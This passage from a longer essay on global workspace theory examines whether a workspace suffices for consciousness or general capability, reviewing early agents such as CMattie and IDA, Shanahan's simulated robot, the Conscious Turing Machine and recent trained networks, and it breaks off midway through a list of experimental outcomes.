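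Birch describes a trade-off that makes the retreat hard to reverse. A demanding condition, such as having the complete human broadcast network, has good support because people can report what they experience, but it applies to no other animal. A weaker condition would cover more creatures, but the weaker it is, the less evidence there is from humans that it is sufficient. A machine with four modules and one shared variable would meet only a very weak condition.

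### Adding a condition

The last reply is to accept that a workspace is not enough for consciousness and look for what else is needed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the missing ingredient X, and they think two objections depend on it. In the small-network objection, X is whatever tiny systems lack. In the objection that a theory about which states are conscious within a person cannot be used to determine which beings are conscious, X is something that all people share. They are sympathetic to both objections but don't want appeals to X to end the discussion. They therefore think anyone who proposes an X should address whether it is plausible, whether the science of consciousness gives us a reason to believe in it, and whether the artificial system under discussion lacks it.

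Some of the candidates they discuss, such as the capacity to think or to act as an agent, would probably exclude a five-neuron network. Shevlin suggests the bigger change of ascribing consciousness based on what the whole system can do.

Theorists could exclude the toy systems by requiring a minimum size, a minimum complexity or living tissue, but Albantakis considers it unscientific to add such a requirement merely to avoid an uncomfortable result if it explains nothing further. A size requirement can also fail to exclude a simple system, since the line of ten billion neurons would pass any test of size. Her standard is close to the first of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's questions, and all three would reject a requirement whose only merit is that it excludes the robot.

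Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also give a reason not to be too troubled by small systems. They say that simplicity is a virtue in a theory and that most functional theories describe roles elegant enough for a simple system to fill, so a theory that escaped the objection would be less attractive in that respect. This seems to conflate two kinds of simplicity, since a theory can be short to state and still require a lot of the system. For example, "It can learn any trade that a person can learn" is a short condition, but no network of five neurons will ever meet it. Very small systems can satisfy workspace theory because its conditions concern the routing of information. A theory about what a system can do might be just as simple even if no very small system could satisfy it.

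### The same argument about capability

The same argument can be made about general capability instead of consciousness. If a global workspace is sufficient for general capability, then every system with a workspace is generally capable. The charger robot has a workspace by the usual checklist but is not generally capable, so a workspace is not sufficient for general capability.

The important change is in what is claimed about the robot. The claim that it isn't conscious rests on intuition, but the test with the beeping charger showed how limited the robot is.

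We can prove without a test that the smallest networks can't do some simple tasks. Suppose that a lamp either flashes or stays dark at each of six moments, then does so at six more, and the task is to say whether the two sequences were the same. The first sequence can take 2⁶ = 64 forms. A system that always answers correctly must be in a different internal state after each of them, because if two sequences left it in the same state, it would respond identically to whatever came next. Five on-off neurons have only 2⁵ = 32 states, so they will fail for some sequences however we connect them, and whether or not they form a workspace. They could avoid this only by storing information elsewhere, for example by using the robotic limb to make marks on paper. In general, a system needs at least *k* on-off units to remember whether the lamp flashed at each of *k* moments. There is no similar proof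 that five neurons are not conscious.

The two versions of the argument are also connected, since people deny consciousness to a simple robot partly because it is so limited. That is why general intelligence appears among Shevlin's criteria. Shiller agrees that people use flexibility and creativity as a rough guide to consciousness, but he thinks that this guide has no basis in theory and that nothing about consciousness obviously requires intelligence. If he is right, the robot's failure to find its charger is weak evidence about whether it is conscious. The argument about consciousness therefore depends on an inference from "it can do very little" to "it isn't conscious", which is not part of the argument about capability.

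The argument has weak points. General capability comes in degrees, and there is no agreed amount that a system must have, so people would dispute whether a moderately flexible machine counts as generally capable. This does not matter for the charger robot, which is far below any sensible threshold. A more serious limitation is that few people hold the view the argument refutes. VanRullen and Kanai, for example, expect flexibility only when a workspace has enough diverse modules to draw on. The simple systems show that this condition is needed.

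### The replies after the change

A theorist cannot accept the result when it concerns general capability. No observation would contradict the claim that the robot is conscious, but the robot's behavior contradicts the claim that it is generally capable. It does not help to say that the robot has a very small amount of general capability, as Albantakis might say that a simple system has a very small amount of consciousness. Two ordinary instructions without any workspace would also get the robot to its lamp. We would have to attribute the same slight generality to those instructions, so we could not credit it to the workspace.

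Limiting the claim to humans still makes sense, but it makes the claim much less interesting. People may owe their flexibility to a workspace that operates alongside everything else in a human brain. An engineer who wants to build a capable machine would then need to know what the rest of the brain consists of, which the limited claim leaves out.

One can still reply that the robot has no real workspace, and this reply is easier to test when the question is about capability rather than consciousness. Birch's difficulty was that nobody can say which receivers a broadcast network may lose before consciousness disappears, because nobody has an independent way to check when it disappears. Researchers can check capability by disconnecting the receivers one at a time and giving the system the same tasks after each change. They could also vary the number of different messages that the workspace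 can hold. If performance on new tasks collapsed below a certain number of receivers or messages, that would be a good reason to reserve the term "global workspace" for systems above that number.

This reply risks being circular. If a theorist concludes that a system's workspace is not a real one because the system is incapable, then "a workspace is sufficient for general capability" becomes true by definition and uninformative. To avoid this, the theorist has to set a structural standard for what counts as a workspace before seeing how the system performs.

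The reply that adds a condition, X, also survives, and researchers can test Albantakis's objection to it by comparing four versions of a system: one with neither the workspace nor X, one with only the workspace, one with only X, and one with both. If X were a large and varied set of modules, for example, the version with only X could connect those modules directly to one another. If the system with both handles new tasks far better than any of the others, then X and the workspace each explain part of that ability, even though neither is sufficient alone. If the system with only X does just as well as the system with both, the extra condition has rescued the theory in name only, because X accounts for the performance without the workspace.

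## Early software agents, a simulated robot and brain models built as workspaces

Between the late 1990s and 2006, researchers built several working systems based on Baars's theory. Two were office programs, one steered a simulated robot, and one simulated a classic psychology experiment. All were far more elaborate than the charger robot, so they better test whether a workspace brings general capability when its modules perform substantial tasks.

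### CMattie, the seminar organiser

Stan Franklin's research group at the University of Memphis wrote CMattie, short for "Conscious Mattie", to take over a job from a secretary called Mattie. Seminar organisers e-mail the program in ordinary English. It has to work out what each message is about, ask for missing details, and send a weekly announcement to a mailing list. *Realizing “Consciousness” In Software Agents* (Bogner, 1999) describes the workspace, which Bogner contributed to the project.

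The modules handle reading e-mail, two kinds of memory, emotions (which make some actions more urgent than others), choosing actions, and monitoring the rest of the program. Small programs called codelets do nearly all the work inside the modules, and each has a single job. For instance, one carries the date of a seminar, and another checks for two seminars in the same room at the same time.

Codelets compete for the workspace in groups. The program groups strongly linked codelets, then compares the average activation of each group. The group with the highest average wins if that average exceeds a threshold. If no group wins, the program lowers the threshold by ten per cent and tries again. Bogner used averages instead of totals so that large groups would have no advantage.

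A log in the thesis records one of these contests, over an e-mail announcing a talk. The codelet carrying the message type had an activation of 0.7, and nine others, carrying details such as the room and the time, had 0.45 each, so the group's average was (0.7 + 9 × 0.45)/10 = 0.475. Nothing won at a threshold of 0.478. When the threshold fell to 0.430, the group won, ahead of single codelets at 0.45.

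The winning group's information goes to every codelet in the program. In this case it includes the day, the room, the title of the talk and the speaker's name, each with a label. Codelets that recognise a label can act on the information, and the others ignore it. The codelets that choose actions might respond by filling in part of the weekly announcement. A separate short-term memory keeps up to seven recent broadcasts for codelets that were inactive at the time.

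Bogner reports eight tests, nearly all on the same ten e-mails, and a score of 100 per cent on each. But the tests checked only whether the workspace worked as designed, for example whether the group with the highest average won and whether every codelet was listening for the broadcast. Most of the other modules were unfinished, so the tests used simple stand-ins that read their data from text files. The thesis has no results for the complete agent, which Bogner expected in spring 2000.

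There are better figures for VMattie, an earlier program that did the same job without CMattie's competition and broadcast. In a four-week test it received 55 messages and correctly extracted the details from all but two (96.4 per cent), where a missing space between words led it to get the date and title wrong. All its announcements were correct. VMattie had a shared store for the details of the latest e-mail, so it wasn't entirely without a workspace, but it shows that the routine part of the job could be done without a workspace like CMattie's.

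CMattie was supposed to go further than VMattie, which couldn't learn and couldn't deal with one-off events or e-mails that had two purposes. But besides the workspace, CMattie had new memories, new learning mechanisms and many more codelets, so even a much better score would not have shown that the workspace was responsible. The program's control panel could start the other modules without the workspace, and Bogner suggested using this to compare the agent running "consciously" and "unconsciously". The thesis doesn't report such a comparison.

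CMattie's workspace could fit into many different agents, but it didn't give any of them general capability. By July 1999 the software framework for the workspace had about 60,000 lines of code, and Bogner designed it for reuse in other agents. To give CMattie a different job, programmers could keep the code for competition and broadcast much the same, but they would have to replace the sixteen types of message that CMattie recognises, the slots for details such as "speaker" and "room", the available actions, and the codelets that detect conflicts. Bogner describes these agents as extremely domain-specific and names the workspace as one of the few parts that are not.

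Bogner's claims were fairly modest. Bogner hoped the workspace would lead to "smarter" software by letting codelets recruit help with new or ambiguous problems, but wrote in the thesis that the design had yet to be proven in more complex settings. Bogner also did not claim there that CMattie is sentient.

### IDA, which assigned sailors to jobs

The same group's next agent, IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), had a harder job. According to Franklin's *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work*, the US Navy employed about 280 people, called detailers, to find each sailor a new post when the old one ended. IDA was to do this work by e-mail. It had to consult several databases, follow about sixty Navy policies, keep moving costs down, and negotiate with the sailor.

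IDA's modules include ones for perception, memory, choosing actions, weighing up jobs, and planning dates. Its codelets compete in groups, much as CMattie's do. Attention codelets watch for situations that seem to need help from the rest of the system, gather the codelets that hold the relevant information, and raise their own activation to improve the group's chances of winning. The winning group's information goes to all codelets.

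To judge how well a job suits a sailor, IDA uses a weighted sum,

fitness = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where each f measures how good the job is in one respect, such as moving costs, and each w says how much that respect matters. IDA then tries out dates for leave, travel and training to see whether the sailor could arrive on time. Arrival within the job's time window gives a gap of zero, and every month outside the window adds one.

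IDA computes the sum through the workspace. Each value of f gets its own broadcast, which prompts other codelets to work out the next value. This follows the theory, but an ordinary loop would give the same answer, so the workspace can't be what makes IDA good at matching sailors to jobs, at least in this step.

To decide which job to offer, the program uses several codelets with different priorities. A codelet that gives most weight to low moving costs, for example, competes to broadcast a proposal for a job with low moving costs. If no other codelet broadcasts an objection or a rival proposal within a certain time, the program marks the job as one to offer. To prevent two codelets from repeating rival proposals forever, the program gives each repeated proposal less activation than the last and shortens the time allowed for objections. Franklin based this procedure on the psychologist William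 James's theory that people act on an idea unless an opposing idea comes to mind.

When Franklin described IDA, it had not dealt with any sailors who were really looking for a new post. Two years into the five-year project, the Navy had decided it wanted a separate agent for every sailor and every command instead. Detailers tested IDA by playing sailors, but Franklin gives no scores from those sessions and no comparison with human decisions. *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (Franklin et al., 2005) says the model behind IDA doesn't predict numerical data from experiments. The paper presents the model as a working agent whose design suggests hypotheses about human thinking.

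Accounts of what IDA could do differ slightly. Baars and Franklin (2003) write that it automates "the entire set of tasks" of a human personnel agent, whereas Franklin's case study excludes writing the final orders. In *"Conscious" Software Agents*, Franklin calls IDA "conscious" in the sense that it implements Baars's theory, and treats whether it is sentient as a separate question.

IDA handled only one group of sailors, the aircraft technicians. The original plan was to make a new version for each of the other groups by adding the relevant knowledge by hand. Franklin believed that, with enough additional knowledge, the same technology could automate the work of travel agents, bank loan officers and any other "human information agent". IDA would still lack general capability, because someone would have to write each new job into it, whereas a human detailer who moved to a travel agency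 could learn the job by doing it.

The group later developed IDA into LIDA, a general model of the mind, with the added L standing for "learning". It also produced a software framework for building agents based on LIDA. Adding learning was sensible, since an agent that learned a new job would need less rewriting. But someone must still connect each LIDA agent to its surroundings and give it a set of possible actions. If a LIDA agent did learn a new job, researchers would need a further test to find out how much the workspace and the learning mechanisms had each contributed.

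### A robot that rehearses its actions

In *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (2006), Murray Shanahan describes a simulated robot that uses a workspace to work out what an action would lead to before carrying it out. Its control network has almost 40,000 artificial neurons and more than three million connections. Each neuron is a small look-up table that compares its input with stored patterns and gives the output paired with the closest match, or gives no output if no pattern is close enough.

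The network has four main modules, for vision, reward and punishment, choosing actions, and rehearsal. The rehearsal module contains three pairs of areas. The first area in each pair receives the image in the workspace, and the second responds with the image expected to follow a certain action by the robot. These predicted images compete, and a circuit modelled on the basal ganglia (brain structures that help select actions) picks the one that becomes the next image in the workspace. The workspace also sends its image to neurons that signal reward or punishment.

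In the test, the robot stands in front of a green cylinder. There is a red cylinder to its right and a blue one to its left, but its camera is too narrow to show either. Training has made red bad and blue good, and has also given the robot a stronger tendency to turn right than left when it sees green. Shanahan lists what happened during one run, counting in update cycles of about three-quarters of a second:

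- By cycle 7 the green image is in the workspace. Turning right is the preferred action, but a veto holds it back.
- At cycle 8 the predicted red image replaces the green one. The punishment neurons become active, and the preference for turning right weakens.
- By cycle 16 turning left has become the preferred action, and the green image is back in the workspace for a second rehearsal.
- At cycle 20 the predicted blue image is in the workspace and the reward neurons are active. The preference for turning left soon becomes strong enough to lift the veto.
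- At cycle 23, about 17 seconds after the start, the robot turns left.

Shanahan presents this as an episode from a typical run and doesn't report the number of trials or a success rate. He measured how much information the three receiving areas shared with the workspace and found that it peaked when the network was in a stable state. It did not always peak in all three areas at once, because an area with no stored pattern close to the broadcast falls silent.

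The rehearsal matters in this episode because without it the robot would have turned right, towards the red cylinder. It is less clear that the broadcast matters, since with one starting image and two possible actions, a builder could get the same rehearsal by wiring the green image directly to the two predictions. Broadcast might be more useful if the network had thousands of areas and nobody knew in advance which of them had a relevant prediction. Shanahan imagines a future robot with 100,000 such areas instead of six, but calls that science fiction.

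The robot depends entirely on its training, in which a fixed script sets the inputs and outputs of every area. If someone swapped the red and blue cylinders, the network would still predict blue on the left, and the robot would turn towards red. The builder would have to run a new script to fix this. The failure resembles the charger robot's drive to the window, even though this network has tens of thousands of neurons and can look ahead.

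Shanahan acknowledges that the network can't combine parts of its representations to form new ones, as a person does who understands "the dog chased the cat" and so can understand "the cat chased the dog". It also ignores most possible plans and can backtrack only crudely. Shanahan adds in a footnote that the robot uses the workspace only to deliberate, not to put together a quick response to a new situation. The system therefore lacks one of the main ways in which a workspace is supposed to make a mind flexible. Shanahan claims that the design is workable, and puts words like "conscious" in quotation marks when applying them to the robot.

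### A network for the Stroop task

In 1998 Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Changeux published a neural network that simulates the Stroop task, as an early version of the global neuronal workspace. In this task, people see a word such as "red" printed in green and have to name the colour of the ink. They are slower and make more mistakes than when they read the word or name a patch of green, because reading interferes with naming the ink.

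As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note, the 1998 theory connects five kinds of module to the workspace: perception, long-term memory, evaluation, attention and movement. The simulation is much simpler, with units for ink colours, words and spoken answers, and signals for alertness and reward. These specialised units can read words or name colours on their own. When the ink colour and the word conflict, a separate population of workspace neurons becomes active.

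The workspace neurons form competing patterns of activity, and only one pattern can dominate at a time. The dominant pattern strengthens some specialised units and suppresses others through descending connections, so a useful pattern here favours the ink over the word. The network finds such a pattern by trial and error. A reward after a correct answer helps to stabilise the current pattern, and an error makes the network more likely to switch to another.

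The main result was that workspace activity rose while the network was learning the new task or performing with effort, and after it made an error. The three researchers used this to predict what brain scans should show in people, especially in two regions at the front of the brain. They weren't trying to measure general ability, and they denied that the model fully described a conscious workspace.

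Of the four systems, this one comes closest to showing that a workspace can be useful. The network does routine tasks without the workspace and needs it when an automatic response is wrong. It also finds the right pattern itself, whereas the builders of the charger robot and of Shanahan's robot had to supply the solution. But the new task uses the same colours, words and answers as the old ones, and a reward signal indicates whether each answer was right. The network's flexibility is limited to choosing between responses that its specialised units can already produce, so it could not sort the words by length or name a shape unless someone added the necessary units.

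### Do the four systems have a global workspace?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make two complaints about this tradition, citing CMattie, IDA and Shanahan's robot. The first is that the builders generally didn't state the theory's necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness, which makes it hard to tell whether their systems really have a workspace.

This is a fair criticism. Bogner, for example, checks CMattie against nine functions that Baars attributes to consciousness, including learning, decision-making and setting priorities, and concludes that the software implements each to some extent. But the list covers what a workspace should be good for rather than what a system has to contain, and a program could set priorities well without any broadcast. Several of Bogner's examples were also still only plans for IDA.

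But the builders did describe their mechanisms in detail, so we can apply the four conditions of Butlin and colleagues ourselves.

| Condition | CMattie | IDA | Shanahan's robot | Stroop network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel modules | Yes in the design, though stand-ins replaced most of them in the tests | Yes | Yes, on a very small scale | Yes, but few and simple |
| Limited workspace | Yes, one group of codelets at a time | Yes, one group of codelets at a time | Yes, one image at a time | Yes, one dominant pattern at a time |
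| Global broadcast | Yes, to all codelets | Yes, to all codelets | Doubtful: vision gets no direct broadcast | Yes, if influence on the specialised units counts |
| State-dependent attention | Yes, a broadcast can activate codelets that then compete | Yes, a proposal can prompt an objection | Yes, each image leads to the next predictions | Yes, the current pattern favours some inputs |

The robot is the most doubtful case. Its workspace sends images to the three rehearsal areas and to the reward and punishment neurons, but the visual module is affected only indirectly, when a change of preferred action causes it to resend the original image. On a strict reading, the broadcast isn't global. It might pass on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's list, where "sufficiently many" modules are enough, but their list also requires the workspace to process what it holds. Shanahan says that the workspace should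 not be thought of as storing or processing information, and compares it to the infrastructure of a communications network. In the program, though, the workspace is a layer of neurons that can hold an image for several cycles, so it arguably does more than Shanahan's description allows.

A different problem with IDA is deciding what to count as the workspace. Franklin uses the word for IDA's working memory, where the program keeps e-mail details, possible jobs and trial dates. Much of this is never broadcast, so IDA doesn't fully meet the third condition if the working memory is the global workspace. It does much better if we apply the conditions to the group of codelets that wins the competition, the part Franklin calls "consciousness".

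It is debatable whether the Stroop network counts, because its workspace neurons turn some specialised units up and others down rather than sending them a message such as "the ink is green". Anyone who thinks a broadcast must carry content for the modules to use could reasonably refuse to count this, although according to the theory behind the model, this is how a workspace works in the brain.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's second complaint is that the systems are very simple and have a narrow range of abilities that nobody could extend without significant changes to the architecture. They mean this as a weakness in the case for calling the systems conscious, but it is the most useful thing about them for the question of general capability. CMattie and IDA meet the four conditions on a reasonable reading. People who believed in the theory worked on them for years, so they are not tiny networks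 invented as counterexamples, yet each could do only the job its builders had prepared it for.

These systems are weaker evidence on whether a workspace helps. The modules of the 1990s were poor at language and learned little, and a workspace can't pass on knowledge that no module has. The same competition and broadcast might have achieved much more with better modules.

### The Conscious Turing Machine

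The Conscious Turing Machine, by the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Lenore Blum, is named after Alan Turing's simple model of a computer. The design makes it easier to separate the workspace's contribution from that of the modules.

The machine has many processors, which are its modules, and a short-term memory with room for a single item, called a chunk. At every clock tick, each processor submits a chunk containing its address, the time, a brief message, and the processor's numerical ratings of the message's importance.

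The chunks compete in pairs in a knockout tournament until one is left, which takes ten rounds with 1,024 processors. If two chunks have strengths a and b, the first wins with probability a/(a + b), so the less important chunk can still win. The winner goes into the next round with the combined strength a + b.

Suppose there are four chunks, with strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and that the first two meet in the first round. The chunk with strength 4 wins that match with probability 4/6. It carries a strength of 6 into the final, where its opponent has 1 + 1 = 2, so it wins the final with probability 6/8. Its overall chance is

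4/6 × 6/8 = 4/8,

which is exactly its share of the total strength. The same thing happens in a tournament of any size. If S₁, S₂, … , Sₕ are the combined strengths after each round, a chunk of strength a wins with probability

a/S₁ × S₁/S₂ × … × Sₕ₋₁/Sₕ = a/Sₕ,

because everything in the middle cancels. A processor's chance of being heard therefore doesn't depend on where it sits in the tournament. It would if winners kept only their own strength. The chunk with strength 4 would then win about 53 per cent of the time if it met the 2 first, and about 57 per cent if it met one of the 1s first.

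The machine broadcasts the winning chunk to all the processors in a single step. Blum and Blum illustrate the benefit with someone at a party who can't remember an acquaintance's name. A processor submits a request for the name, and if the request wins the tournament, every other processor receives it. One may respond with the name, or with a clue such as where the two people met, and that response has to win a tournament of its own. The request doesn't have to be addressed to the processor that has the answer. If two processors' messages are repeatedly useful to each other, the processors form a direct link and can exchange such messages without the workspace.

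Nearly all the machine's abilities are in its processors. The tournament compares only the numbers attached to the chunks, not the messages themselves. The processors have to interpret each broadcast, choose what to send next, and use their errors to adjust how much importance they give their own messages. Each processor is a computer with its own memory and program, and a single such computer can run any program given enough time and memory, so the workspace doesn't increase the range of problems the machine could solve in principle. It can still matter a great deal in practice, because it lets processors get help from others they have no link to. However, only one of the 1,024 chunks gets through in each tournament.

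The charger robot would need better processors as well as a better competition to act on the charger's beeps. When the charger beeped, light always outbid sound. Under Blum and Blum's rules, the sound module would win the second step about 23 per cent of the time, because it bid 0.5 out of a total of 2.2. "Beep to the right" would then reach every module, including the wheels, but the wheels would carry on as before because they have no rule for beeps.

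## Small trained networks and whether they use their workspace

In nearly all the systems described so far, a programmer or a fixed training script determined what each module did with a broadcast. Since about 2021, researchers have also built networks that learn this from examples. Training might fix the charger robot's main weakness, which was that a module could do nothing with a message it had no rule for. It also creates a new uncertainty, because the builders don't know what the network does with its workspace.

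### Modules that learn to share a few slots

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, added a small workspace to several existing kinds of neural network. It consists of a few slots, each of which holds a list of numbers. In every round, each slot turns its current content into a query. Each module supplies a key, which describes what it has to offer, and a value, which is the offer itself. The better a module's key matches the query, the larger its share of the slot. If three modules score 2, 1 and 0 for a slot, their shares are

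e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.67, e¹/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.24 and e⁰/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.09.

In a stricter version, only the few modules with the highest scores may write. Every module then reads from the slots by the same kind of matching. The design therefore has competition for limited space, a broadcast, and state-dependent attention, because a slot's current contents shape its next query. It also reduces computation. Comparing 100 modules with one another takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons a round, whereas writing to and reading from five slots takes 2 × 100 × 5 = 1,000.

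It is less clear that all these networks have modules in the required sense. One version adds the workspace to a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and treats each position in the input, such as a patch of an image, as a module. Every position goes through the same computation, so these modules differ only in what they contain. Other versions use separate recurrent modules that can specialise during training, which fits the condition better.

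The gains varied a lot. In one test, the network is given a video of objects moving around a grid and has to identify where a particular object ends up, even if another object has covered it. The ordinary Transformer was right 70.8 per cent of the time, and the two workspace versions 71.1 and 71.3 per cent. Results for the same network differed by up to 0.4 points between training runs, so there is hardly any difference between the three.

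A test with bouncing balls gave a much larger effect. Goyal and colleagues scored how cleanly a network kept the balls apart, with 1 as a perfect score. The score was 0.28 without a workspace, 0.15 with two slots, 0.49 with four, 0.92 with five, 0.89 with eight and 0.35 with ten. They take the drop at ten slots as support for limited capacity, and it is some of the best evidence that a bottleneck can be useful. But the two-slot workspace did worse than none, so the benefit depended on the workspace being the right size for the task.

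The test closest to general capability used Atari video games. The networks trained on one of three games for ten million steps, then on one of twelve others for ten million more. Over the 36 pairs of games, networks with a workspace typically scored 11 per cent higher on the second game and 13 per cent higher on the first than networks without one. The workspace helped the networks somewhat to learn a new game without losing skill at the old one, but they still needed a full round of training for each.

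### A workspace that adds by counting

VanRullen's group has been building parts of the design he and Kanai proposed. In *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023) connected pretrained networks for different kinds of input through one shared code, and trained the translation between them partly by cycle consistency. They then removed or switched off parts of the system to see what depended on them, a method called ablation, and found that performance depended critically on both the shared workspace and the cycle training. *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025) combines a workspace with a world model, a network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), other follow-ups used a workspace to link pretrained vision and language networks in 2025 and built one into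 pretrained language models in 2026.

The group's clearest test of reasoning is a network that adds single digits. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, gave it three modules. One reads a digit, one adds 1 to the digit in the workspace, and one gives the answer. A router selects which module may use the workspace at each step. For 3 + 2, it should select the input module to load the 2, then the adding module three times, then the output module. Sums above 9 keep only their last digit.

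The router learned this sequence from the correct answers alone. With hand-written modules, the network got every sum right. A second version, which read photographs of handwritten digits, got 90 per cent right. It learned its adding module in a separate stage, during which Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen supplied the right sequence of steps.

The network was then tested on some values of the first number that had been left out of training. It beat a standard recurrent network and a Transformer in all but one condition, with fewer parameters than either. Its internal states also showed it counting up one step at a time, while those of the other two networks barely changed over time.

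However, the comparison favours the workspace network because the version tested had a hand-written adding module. It had to learn only how many times to call a ready-made "add 1" operation, while its rivals had to learn arithmetic from scratch. Testing a rival with the same operation but no workspace would show how much of the advantage came from the workspace.

The network also lacks state-dependent attention, one of the four conditions of Butlin and colleagues. Its router receives only the first number, so nothing in the workspace can affect which module comes next. Addition still works, because the first number determines how many steps are needed. Doubling a digit would require state-dependent attention, because the number of steps depends on the digit in the workspace. Turning 2 into 4 takes two steps, while turning 4 into 8 takes four.

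### Agents that must remember two cues

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, tested small agents in a simulated room made of squares. The agents learned by imitating an "oracle", a program with perfect knowledge of the task that picks the right action at every step. The main test compared three of them:

- A reactive agent chooses each action from what it currently sees and has no memory.
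- A recurrent agent has 64 units that carry information from one step to the next.
- The workspace agent has a recurrent network too, plus a workspace of four slots with 16 numbers each.

In each episode the agent briefly receives two cues, a colour and a type of object. It must remember both while it moves around the empty room, then report the colour at a first signal and the object at a second. Phua trained 20 copies of each agent for 4,000 episodes each, giving every copy a different random seed (the number that sets its random starting point).

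The workspace agent chose the right action in 90.7 per cent of steps, the recurrent agent in 15.2 per cent and the reactive agent in 16.1 per cent. Random guessing among the seven possible actions would give 14.3 per cent. The comparison was uneven because Phua had wired the cues to go only into the workspace. The other two agents have no workspace, so they never received the cues and, as Phua says, were effectively guessing.

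The comparison therefore can't show that a workspace is better than ordinary recurrent memory. A later pilot with five seeds is more informative because its recurrent agent, which had no workspace, could see the cues. That agent was about 80 per cent accurate. The workspace agent in that experiment made the right report every time, so the workspace may still have helped. But the pilot's recurrent agent had an extra self-monitoring module, its results varied widely between seeds, and most of the original gap disappeared once it could see the cues.

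Phua also left the trained workspace agent as it was and took away some or all of its slots.

| Measure | Four slots | Two slots | No slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reports right | 99.5% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Right action per step | 90.7% | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Broadcast index | 0.66 | 0.03 | None |
| How well a decoder can read a cue from the agent's internal state (about 0.5 is the most possible, 0 is chance) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.12 |

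In the abstract, Phua reports a graded decline when the agent loses some of its slots and a collapse when it loses all of them. The introduction also reports the collapse, but says that losing only some slots doesn't gradually reduce access. The abstract's account fits the agent's task performance, which fell steeply when it lost two slots and to zero when it lost all four. The introduction's account fits the decoder's score, which stayed the same with one to four slots left and collapsed only with none.

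The score is flat because the decoder tests for a single fact with two possible values, which fits in one slot. The agent needs room for two cues and for whatever else gets written during the delay. The collapse at zero slots therefore only distinguishes an agent that can store something from one that can store nothing. Phua likens the collapse to ignition but avoids claiming a true threshold.

The broadcast index measures how evenly each slot resembles the others, and it is less informative than its name suggests. With four slots, each is compared with three others, and the highest possible value is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67. With two slots, each is compared with only one other, and the value must be close to 1 − 1² = 0. The measured values of 0.66 and 0.03 are almost exactly what the formula gives for four and two slots, whatever the agent does with the information.

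Some of the other figures are rough. With four slots, single decisions at the moment of reporting were right 89.2 per cent of the time, but both reports were right in 99.5 per cent of episodes. Two reports can't both be right more often than either is on average, so the two figures must come from different ways of scoring reports. The large effects of removing slots don't depend on this discrepancy.

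It is doubtful that the agent meets the usual criteria for a global workspace. Each new item goes into the first empty slot, or overwrites the first slot when all are full. Items don't compete for slots, and the slots' contents don't affect what enters next. Phua acknowledges that the design tests limited capacity and broadcast, not competition. The broadcast is also narrow, because the slots feed only the part of the agent that chooses actions.

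### When the workspace carries noise

In another experiment, Phua added random noise to the slots after the agent had written to them and before it read them. With noise at 4 per cent of the signal's strength, the workspace agent's reports fell from 100 to 75 per cent correct. At 10 per cent they were close to chance. Exposing the network to such noise during training, a standard way of making it sturdier, didn't help, nor did another standard training method.

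Phua concludes that broadcasting amplifies internal noise. This is a reason not to assume that a workspace makes a system more reliable, since an error in the shared store reaches everything that reads from it. But only one part of this agent reads from the store, so the experiment doesn't show that sending a message to many modules makes the noise worse. The pilot agent without a workspace wasn't much more robust. When Phua put noise into its recurrent memory instead, it dropped to 75 per cent at a noise level of about 6 per cent.

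An agent with an added self-model did far better. The self-model summarises the agent's internal state and estimates how likely its next report is to be right. This agent still scored above 80 per cent when the noise was half as strong as the signal. It resisted noise even when Phua switched the self-model off and let the agent act directly from the workspace, so the protection seems to come from how it was trained rather than from checking its own messages.

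The self-model lets Phua's agent detect its own errors, which the charger robot couldn't do. With the self-model, the agent gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones in 92 per cent of comparisons. Without it, this fell to 50 per cent, which is chance, although the agent did the task just as well. The workspace alone couldn't supply this ability here, partly because the confidence output receives information only from the self-model.

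The same goes for most of Phua's ablations. If information can reach its destination only through one component, removing that component must hurt performance. The ablation therefore shows that the information took that path, but not what the receiving part did with it. In this task the receiving part had little to do, since the agent only had to reproduce the cues it had stored.

### Where is the football?

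A module can use a broadcast in two ways. In relay, it passes on an answer that another module has already computed. In recombination, it combines the message with information that only it has. Recombination is more interesting for general capability because it lets a system reach answers that none of its modules could reach alone. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) introduces a way to distinguish the two.

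The main model has 6.9 million parameters and answers questions about tiny worlds of four objects, four people and four places. One module reads only records of who holds what, and another reads only records of where each person is, so answering "Where is the football?" requires both modules. Two more modules have no records and only compete for the workspace.

For each word of the answer, the model goes through four rounds. In each round, every module looks up its own records, if it has any, and writes a message. The messages compete, and the workspace receives a mixture in which the winners have most of the weight. All four modules receive this mixture, which influences what they look up next. The final answer comes from one module, which He and Wu call the receiver. In the football example, the receiver is the module that stores where people are. It has no direct access to the workspace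 at the last step, so the broadcast affects the answer only through what the receiver has already done with it.

The model meets the four conditions on a fair reading, since the previous content of the workspace also affects how the next messages compete. He and Wu trained four copies using only the correct answers. On questions about new worlds that needed both kinds of record, the copies got 98 per cent right (2,006 of 2,048). Switching off the workspace lowered their accuracy by between 69 and 78 percentage points on these questions, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed only one kind of record.

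These figures are consistent with the modules working together, but also with one module relaying the whole answer to another. Suppose the module that tracks who holds the football also had access to that person's location. It would send "room", and the receiver would repeat it. The model would still be right almost every time, and it would still fail when someone cut the connection. High accuracy and a large loss after ablation therefore show that something necessary crosses the workspace, but not whether it is half of the answer or all of it.

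To find out, He and Wu take a message from one world and transplant it into another. In the first world Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second world Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They run the model on the first world but replace the message about the football with the one from the second. There are three likely outcomes:

- If the receiver ignores the message, it still answers "room".
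- If the message contains a finished answer, the receiver repeats "kitchen".
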